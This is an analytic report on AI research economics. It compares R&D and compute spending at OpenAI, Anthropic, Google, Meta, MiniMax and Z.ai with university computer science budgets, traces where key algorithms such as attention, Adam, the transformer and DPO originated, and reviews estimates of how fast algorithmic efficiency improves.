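$3.96 billion / $7.81 billion = 0.51

Computer science research at all US universities combined cost about half as much as R&D at OpenAI. But the two figures cover years that overlap by only six months, which matters because OpenAI is growing so fast. If its R&D spending was already growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have been about $5 billion over the universities' fiscal year, and the universities would have spent 0.8 times as much as OpenAI.

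If university spending on computer science research grew by another 9.4% in 2025, it reached $4.3 billion, less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D that year. OpenAI's R&D in 2025 cost more than the combined research in all subjects at the eight American universities that spent the most in fiscal 2024. Businesses funded $188 million of university computer science research in fiscal 2024, an amount OpenAI spends on R&D in under four days at its 2025 rate.

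OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its 2024 R&D budget on chips, which left $2.8 billion for staff and everything else. Universities spent more than that on computer science. Because doctoral students cost far less than OpenAI's researchers, universities almost certainly paid for the work of many more people, but they could not afford experiments on the same scale.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Among the leading labs, Anthropic now has the best public accounts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public, is dated October 26. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent less on these in the whole of 2025, $7.33 billion, according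 to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*.

These sums are larger than Anthropic's spending on research because they evidently include the chips that serve its customers. Before the filing, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers. These add up to $6.8 billion, 7% below the figure in the prospectus, so the press reports were roughly right about the total but could still have been wrong about the split.

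By that estimate, research took 60% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. Its share was probably smaller in the first half of 2026, because revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier and serving customers must have taken many more chips. A 60% share for that half would have been $5.4 billion.

Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI compared them with Anthropic:

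| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research computing | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing to serve users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other costs | included above | $86 million | $48 million |

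Both Chinese companies spent two and a half to three times as much on research computing as on their entire staff. AI research differs in this way from most fields of science, where people are the main expense.

Google and Meta publish their total R&D spending but not how much of it goes to AI. For 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $49 billion and Meta about $44 billion. These totals cover everything from search and advertising to self-driving cars and virtual-reality headsets.

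Computing capacity gives a better idea of how their AI labs compare with OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's AI lab 1 million. DeepMind may therefore have had nearly as much computing capacity as OpenAI, or even more. The estimate for DeepMind is very uncertain, ranging from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. The figures for all these labs include computing used to serve users as well as for research.

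### How OpenAI divides its computing

For 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's computing went into the models it released:

| Use | Cost in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and training | about $4.5 billion | two thirds |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | a quarter |

The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave to investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. They put training at $3 billion for the year and research computing at $1 billion, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which would mean OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024. The documents relied on projections for the last three months of the year, but they are consistent with the audited accounts that leaked later. Those accounts show $7.81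 billion for R&D, enough to cover $5 billion of computing plus salaries, and $2.65 billion for delivering products, enough to cover $1.8 billion of serving.

The cost of the final training runs is an outside estimate. For GPT-4.5, by far the largest run, Epoch AI multiplied estimates of the number of H100 chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of using one chip for an hour ($1.50 to $3). For example, using 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million.

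For the other models, it started from an estimate of training compute and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main product, took somewhere between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and achieved 30% of that speed (its utilisation). The run would then have needed about 19 million chip-hours, which would cost $37 million at $2 each. That is less than 1% of OpenAI's spending on research computing for the year.

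The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various sizes, model-generated training data, tests of ideas before a big run, and models that OpenAI never released. The exact split among these is unknown. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for the two Chinese companies and found that final runs took 12% of research computing at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, compared with 10% at OpenAI. OpenAI spent over 20 times as much on research computing as either of them, so the pattern isn't limited to the largest labs.

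A lab that is behind can in principle copy what works and skip many of the experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its computing. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without video models, the share for final runs at MiniMax falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies, which seems right.

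The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look for bugs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the cost. But even if OpenAI's final runs used chips three times as efficiently as the rest of its research, they would account for only about a quarter of its research FLOP.

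OpenAI then shifted its priorities towards its users, and in 2025 it split its computing about evenly between research and serving, according to Epoch AI. The leaked accounts suggest a somewhat larger share for research. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D that year and $6.05 billion for delivering its products, so research made up 64% of the two combined. The difference may arise because OpenAI also bought computing from other cloud companies.

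These figures give rough limits on what OpenAI spent on new algorithms in 2024. It spent at most about $7.3 billion, which is the R&D budget minus the cost of the final training runs. This upper limit is surely much too high, because it includes product engineering, making training data and models that failed. The $2 billion of computing that OpenAI called "research" might be a lower limit, but nobody outside the company knows how it separated research from training. The true figure could be half of the R&D budget or less.

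Most research money at the labs buys computing, so when research spending rises, the compute used for experiments usually rises too. If algorithms improved as budgets grew, that alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from the researchers or from the extra compute.

### Capital spending and rented chips

Capital spending is much larger than any of these research budgets. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion, nearly 40 times OpenAI's R&D budget for 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to borrow,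 raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because an R&D budget covers one year and data centres are used for several. If the equipment lasts five years, $740 billion comes to about $150 billion a year, before electricity and staff. That is still almost eight times OpenAI's R&D budget, and most of the capacity will not go to AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If about half of that went to research, OpenAI's research used only 5–8% of the world's supply, even though OpenAI is probably the largest user among the labs.

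Capital spending is also a very poor measure of research at a lab that rents its chips. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Its computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Anthropic now plans to buy some of the chips in data centres that other companies operate, which will move costs from its yearly expenses to its capital spending even if its research stays the same.

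Labs also make long-term commitments to rent chips, which reporters sometimes treat as spending. Tully counts $630 billion in commitments across seven Anthropic contracts, and about 70% of that sum cannot be cancelled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both figures cover years of future computing, for customers as well as research. A commitment for a single year is easier to interpret. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has promised to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If half went to research again, that would be $25 billion, more than OpenAI's entire R&D budget in 2025.

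### Researchers and their pay

Headcount at AI labs has more than doubled every year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws on one estimate that OpenAI's staff grows about 2.3-fold a year and another that headcount across AI labs has grown 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Tadepalli uses a similar growth rate for research labour, with a range of 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold.

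Headcount is a rough measure of research because it includes salespeople, lawyers and office managers, whose share tends to rise as a company turns from research to selling products. In 2025, OpenAI's spending on sales and marketing rose fivefold, while its spending on R&D rose 2.5-fold. The labs also hire many of their researchers from universities and from each other, so the number of AI researchers in the world must have grown more slowly than the labs' staff.

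Computing capacity has grown faster than staff numbers. OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to 1.74 million. But serving users took about half of its computing that year, up from a quarter in 2024, so the capacity available for research grew about threefold, only somewhat faster than the staff. Each employee had perhaps a third more research computing than a year earlier.

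Good figures on pay are scarce, and the best-known ones are extreme. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. That is over $60 million a year, about as much as MiniMax was paying its whole staff. Few researchers get anything like this, but competition has raised pay at the labs more widely. If a lab doubles its researchers' salaries, its R&D budget rises even if it does no more research. Headcount avoids this problem, which is one reason economists such as Tadepalli use it to measure research effort, although it gives the most sought-after researcher the same weight as a new graduate.

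## Which new algorithms came from universities and which from companies

Companies now spend far more on AI research than universities do, but several of the methods used in today's models began at universities, on equipment that a small research group could afford. Companies have done most of the work since then, and the leading ones publish less of it than they used to.

### Eight methods and where they began

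Developers still use all eight methods in the table. The FLOP figures for the transformer, FlashAttention and latent attention come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which adds up the compute used for the experiments in each paper. The figure for residual connections is an upper limit based on the network's size and the number of training steps.

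| Method | Published | Origin | Computing for the first demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | Jacobs University Bremen, University of Montreal | 252 hours on one GPU for the longest run |
| Adam | December 2014 | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | small networks and datasets |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Microsoft Research | up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 152-layer network |
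| Transformer | June 2017 | Google | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Stanford, University at Buffalo | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | Stanford | post-training of models with up to 6 billion parameters |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Muon | late 2024 | an informal group | 2.6 seconds on one A100 chip |

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Earlier neural translation programs represented a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. With attention, the program scores every word of the original for relevance before it writes each new word. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and works from the weighted average. This raised a standard translation-quality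 score from 17.8 to 26.8. Training all five networks in the paper took 693 hours of GPU time, or about 29 days on one chip.

Adam, by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, is a rule for adjusting parameters during training. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of recent corrections and another of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second. As a result, parameters change faster when their corrections are steady than when they are erratic. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use AdamW, a 2017 variant from the University of Freiburg. Adam was also academic work, though the 2014 paper credits support from DeepMind and a Google fellowship, as well as publicly funded Dutch computers.

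Residual connections came from Microsoft, but academics had published a similar idea first. Kaiming He and colleagues cite a Swiss group's "highway networks", which came out in May 2015, seven months before their own paper. Highway networks also carry signals past layers, but through adjustable gates. The Microsoft team used two GPUs for its tests on small images.

All eight people who wrote the transformer paper, including Aidan Gomez, a student at the University of Toronto, did the work at Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the attention from the 2014 translation paper and removed the part that read words one at a time. It also used residual connections, Adam and a method from Edinburgh for splitting words into pieces. The larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. On English-to-French translation, it beat a combination of several Facebook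 models that had taken about 50 times as much compute.

A well-equipped university group could have paid for that experiment. It would have had more trouble assembling eight people to work on one program, because doctoral students in machine learning usually work alone or in small teams (*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, 2024).

Two of the later methods came from Stanford. *FlashAttention* (2022) reduced the traffic between a chip's fast and slow memory. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) simplified post-training on human preferences. Developers used to train a second network to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use reinforcement learning to steer the chatbot towards answers that this network scored highly. DPO skips the second network and trains the chatbot directly to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model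 as a reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported that this worked as well as reinforcement learning or better, with almost no tuning. Meta used DPO for Llama 3.

Keller Jordan and six others, including two researchers at MIT, developed Muon, an optimizer that competes with Adam. It treats the corrections to a layer as one matrix and evens them out, so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. According to PyPI's *Muon optimizer*, the group used it to cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100. They also trained a language model to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $175.

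DeepSeek's latent attention compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens, so that long texts take up less memory. DeepSeek used almost 4,000 times as much compute in its experiments for latent attention as Google used in its experiments for the transformer.

### The methods inside Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Eight famous examples can't show who produces most of the useful work. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more systematic list of 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. He attributes 29 of them to industry and 7 to academia. Industry's share was especially high among methods for spreading training over many chips, at eight out of nine.

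This probably understates what universities contributed. The list treats the transformer as a single innovation from Google, although it contains attention and was trained with Adam. Each paper gets one label, so a method for 8-bit arithmetic counts as industry even though its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Developers also tend to cite their own organisation's work. For example, DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its model. The list excludes post-training methods, such as DPO.

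University papers also used much less compute. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the median was about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for university papers and 10²² for company papers, more than 25 times as much. This comparison includes only six university papers, so the ratio is rough.

### Who makes the models and writes the papers

Universities have almost stopped producing leading models. Stanford HAI, using a list from Epoch AI, counts 95 notable models in 2025. Companies made 87, companies and universities together made 5, and a university alone made 1. Company teams had already produced about 81% of large-scale models in 2022, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Epoch AI chooses notable models by judgement, based on performance, historical importance and citations. A count of models also misses methods such as DPO, which companies use in their own models.

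Universities still produce most AI publications. In 2024 they accounted for 68% of those whose authors' employers are known, and companies accounted for 11.5%. In the United States, companies' share was about a quarter.

Companies are producing fewer of the most-cited AI papers on their own, even as their share of models grows. They wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2021 and 19 of those of 2022 without outside collaborators, but only 6 of those of 2024. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so some of its work must be counted under collaborations. An earlier study, *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), examined deep-learning papers at ten leading conferences and found that the share with at least one company author had risen sharply since 2012, mainly because of the largest technology companies.

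The recent fall could mean that companies do less research of wide interest or that they publish less of their best work. Citations also take years to build up, so the 2024 ranking may still change.

### Four GPUs for a few days

Most academics have very little computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics in April 2024 about how much computing power one person or project could use. The typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 17% said they pre-trained models with under a billion parameters. The survey spread through social media and word of mouth, so it may not represent academics as a whole.

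Some academics have access to more computing power. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the National Science Foundation, lists campus clusters, national machines and internships that give students access to the clusters of Google, Meta or Nvidia. But researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three quarters of the computing time on the national machines from 2014 to 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026).

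Four A100 GPUs running at 40% of their maximum speed do about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month. That would cover the published experiments for 9 of the 27 innovations on Barnett's list that took a measurable amount of compute, though one of the nine also needed the equivalent of more than 1,000 A100s at once. None of the nine dates from 2024. The list has eight innovations from that year, and seven of them took at least 50 times what the four GPUs could do in a month.

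Barnett estimates that the compute used to develop a published innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continues, the median innovation will use about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would take four A100s over 60 years.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

One view is that universities remain a vital source of ideas, because a widely useful idea can take little computing power to develop. Attention was developed with one GPU and is now used in nearly every large language model. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), which compares the texts of academic and company papers, gives the example of translation, where neural methods that academics proposed gradually replaced the older statistical ones after 2014.

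A shortage of chips may even help academics find more efficient algorithms, because researchers with little memory and few GPUs have a strong reason to look for waste. The same savings are worth far more to a company with 100,000 chips. Academics can also work on subjects that no product needs yet, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* describes their research as more diverse than industry's.

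Universities also train the people companies hire. *The Future of Computing Research* (2016) found that two new computing PhDs were going into industry for every one who went into academia. This may be changing. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford's report, says that the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the new graduates went into academia rather than industry.

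People who put more weight on scale reply that ideas were never scarce. Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024. Most proposed improvements do little, and finding the few that matter is expensive. Among the innovations Gundlach and colleagues examined, most of those whose gains don't depend on scale cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5. Other gains show up fully only in large models. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run won't risk it on a method that has only worked on four GPUs. On this view, nobody knows whether an idea is useful until it has been tested at large scale, and only companies can pay for such tests.

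Muon's history supports parts of both arguments. An informal group invented it very cheaply, but at that point it was one of many promising rivals to Adam. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested it at a much larger scale and published a change to the step size that lets developers reuse settings tuned for AdamW. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, now includes both Jordan's version of Muon and Moonshot's.

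The recent algorithms Muon and DPO show that people outside the big labs still invent important things, which rules out the strongest claim for scale. But the adoption of such ideas now depends heavily on companies, though how heavily is uncertain because Barnett measured the compute researchers used, not the minimum they needed. He expects that researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and give up on bad ideas sooner. His figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Counting those would make the companies' advantage look bigger.

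### What the labs keep secret

Leading labs still publish research, but they hold back much of what would help a rival train a better model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only 4 with fully open training code. In 2020, about as many models were released with fully open training code as without any. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University.

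Google DeepMind, once among the most open labs, tightened its rules on publishing. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI now have to wait six months before publication. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit.

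When companies do publish, their methods can spread within months. Google researchers described grouped-query attention, which saves memory, in May 2023, and Meta used it in Llama 2, released that July. Meta published a method for predicting several tokens at once in April 2024, and DeepSeek used a version of it in DeepSeek-V3 that December. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used Muon and DeepSeek's latent attention, which was then 14 months old. These methods all caught on, so the examples probably make methods seem to spread faster than they usually do.

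Unpublished methods also spread when researchers change jobs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data from the firm Zeki, reported by Fortune. They can't take code, but they know which ideas worked and which didn't. This helps rich rivals much more than it helps universities or small open-weight developers.

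Secrecy changes who benefits from a company's research. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and hundreds of others built on it, so the public return was far larger than Google's own. If Google had kept it secret, its rivals would have had to find something similar themselves. If five labs each spent $100 million on experiments to discover the same method, they would spend $500 million in total on one idea. But a company that publishes everything has less reason to fund research. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

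Secrecy also makes it harder to tell where new algorithms come from. Barnett could only study models whose developers described their methods in detail, which excluded the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If those labs make more discoveries and publish fewer of them, universities' share of known innovations could rise while their share of all innovations falls.

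## How fast algorithms improve, and how the rate is measured

Outsiders can estimate how fast algorithms improve without knowing a lab's secrets, by comparing roughly how much compute older and newer models needed for the same result. Most estimates for language models lie between 2.5 and 10 times a year, and one is as high as 60. At 3 times a year, the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and nearly all have wide margins of error.

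### The least compute for a fixed score

The older method tracks the smallest training run that reaches a fixed score:

1. Choose a benchmark and a target score.
2. For each model that reaches the target, calculate the training compute it needed.
3. Keep only the models that needed less compute than every earlier one.
4. Plot their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the rate of progress.

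Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as their target. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They took published code for later networks, trained each one, and recorded how many passes through the training images it took to match AlexNet. Multiplying the passes by the arithmetic in each pass gave the compute. Five networks set new records:

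| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving in arithmetic per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22× | 2× | 44× |

A 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years averages about 1.7-fold a year (44^(1/7)). Hernandez and Brown express this as a doubling every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would have improved chips 11-fold.

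The 44-fold figure depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its creators had stopped there, the measured improvement would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted their parameters during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

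Progress was faster on some other tasks. In translation, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 4 each year.

The choice of performance target affects the estimate even more. An old network can reach an easy target with slightly more compute, so better algorithms seem to save little. It might need vastly more compute to reach a very hard target, in which case nearly all the improvement seems to come from algorithms. This is why estimates for image recognition can differ tenfold.

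### Adding time to a scaling law

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) fitted one formula to about a hundred image-recognition models of different sizes and dates, so they did not have to choose a target. According to a summary by Epoch AI, they found that the compute needed halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval, 4 to 25 months, includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Better algorithms and more compute each accounted for about 45% of the improvement in accuracy, and more data for the other 10%.

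In 2024 Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models:

1. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests. For 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had everything they needed: the release date, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the loss on a standard text collection.
2. They added time to the scaling law. If t is the number of years since a starting date, a network with N parameters counts as having N × e^(at) effective parameters, and D tokens count as D × e^(bt) effective tokens:

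   loss = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

3. They searched for the values of a, b and the other constants that best predicted the models' actual losses.
4. They added a and b. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at a rate of a + b even if N and D stay the same. The halving time is ln 2 / (a + b).

They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models they had left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. To convert this into an annual rate:

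2^(12/8.4) = 2.7

As an annual rate, the interval is 1.8 to 6.3 times, which is evidently the source of the range of 2 to 6 in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People often round the halving time to 8 months, which gives 2.8 times a year.

In the same work, Ho and colleagues calculated that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Over nine years, that is a gain of 22,000^(1/9), or 3.0 times, a year. A halving time of 8.4 months would have produced a 7,400-fold gain over the same period, so a small difference in the annual rate makes a threefold difference to the total. Counted over the eleven years from 2012, when the data begin, a 22,000-fold gain is 2.5 times a year.

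The total is an extrapolation. No comparison between models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold saving, and laboratory tests suggest that much of the gain appears only in large training runs. Ho and colleagues also warn against concluding that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" attributes 60–95% of the improvement in language models to more compute and data, and the rest to better algorithms. It found no strong evidence that algorithms had started to improve much faster at any point. The transformer alone was equivalent to about 7 times more compute, or almost two years of progress at the usual rate, but the interval for that figure runs from 3 to 46.

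This method measures algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. Both measures are vulnerable to errors in the estimated effect of inputs. Here, a mistake about the effect of compute makes algorithmic progress look faster or slower than it was. The remainder also includes gains from better data, which the formula can't distinguish from better use of the same data.

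### Estimates since 2025

Recent estimates for language models are mostly higher. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used their capability scale and its equation, capability = k × log(training compute) + b. To find k, the effect of compute alone, they looked at three families of Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b, the quality of the algorithms and data, for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual saving in compute was

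e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9

or about 6 times a year.

This estimate is less precise than it looks because k comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because extra compute helped those models less, which leaves more of the progress to be explained by algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the range is 1× to 50× a year.

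The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher applied the older method to models from 2023 to 2025, measuring capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen capability levels, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute used to reach it. On the median line, compute falls 16-fold a year. His weighted average, which favours levels with more data, is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

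Each line has only two to eight models on it, and the rates range from 2× to 30,000× a year. A commenter thought the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose training seems to have wasted compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew that objection.

Scher also checked the trend against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run, even though it is smaller.

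A third approach measures the price of using models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark. For a given score, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of this fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models with downloadable weights. Any company can offer these models, so they should sell for not much more than they cost to run. They then divided the yearly fall in price for these models by the improvement in chips, about 1.3-fold a year, which left about 3-fold a year for algorithms.

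Other researchers have found much larger falls in price, up to 900-fold a year, but they measured the price per token. Newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a formula to 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They found that improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period. The midpoints of the two parts are a little over a year and a half apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year. On a mathematics benchmark, it fell by a factor of 11 between the same two parts.

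Another method compares just two models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement. Compute would have had to grow 2 to 5 times a year, or about 40-fold to 4,000-fold over a little more than five years. OpenAI may also have used larger models to help train gpt-oss-20b, and the figure for its training compute would not include that help.

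After reviewing the evidence available at the time, Ho guessed that progress was around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said the guess might change from day to day. The guess is well above most individual estimates because it is meant to include post-training, which most of them leave out.

Tadepalli's estimate from October 2026 is much lower, at 2.5 times a year. It is a weighted average of four rates, with half the weight on *The Price of Progress*. The second and third are the language-model result of 2024 and Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for image recognition. The fourth, 1.09 times a year, covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Tadepalli needed to know how much work AI systems could do with a fixed number of chips, so it makes sense to weight running costs heavily.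 But the average leaves out the estimates of 6 and 16–60 times a year, so it is not really evidence against them. Tadepalli also reports an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) of about 3.6 times a year.

In this table, ranges are 95% intervals unless marked otherwise.

| Source | What gets cheaper | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, image recognition | 1.7× | not given |
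| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training, image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, language | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, language | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training, language | 3.6× | 2–37× |
| Scher | Training, language, catch-up | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training, language, shared progress | 3.5× | not given |
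| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%, one benchmark) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Training, language, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running a model | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× (assumed) |

Several of these rates are close to 3, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that some of them agree well. It also cites a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4 times a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the rate from 2024 is for pre-training before 2023, the price study is about running models in 2024 and 2025, and Amodei didn't publish a calculation.

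### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is progress in reaching capabilities that some model already has, which matters to a company that wants to copy last year's best model. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models when training compute stays the same. It is the more relevant measure for estimating how far research could push AI without more chips.

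Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only the scores, dates and training compute of existing models. To measure frontier progress, researchers must estimate how well old algorithms would have done with today's compute, and they can only extrapolate this from smaller models.

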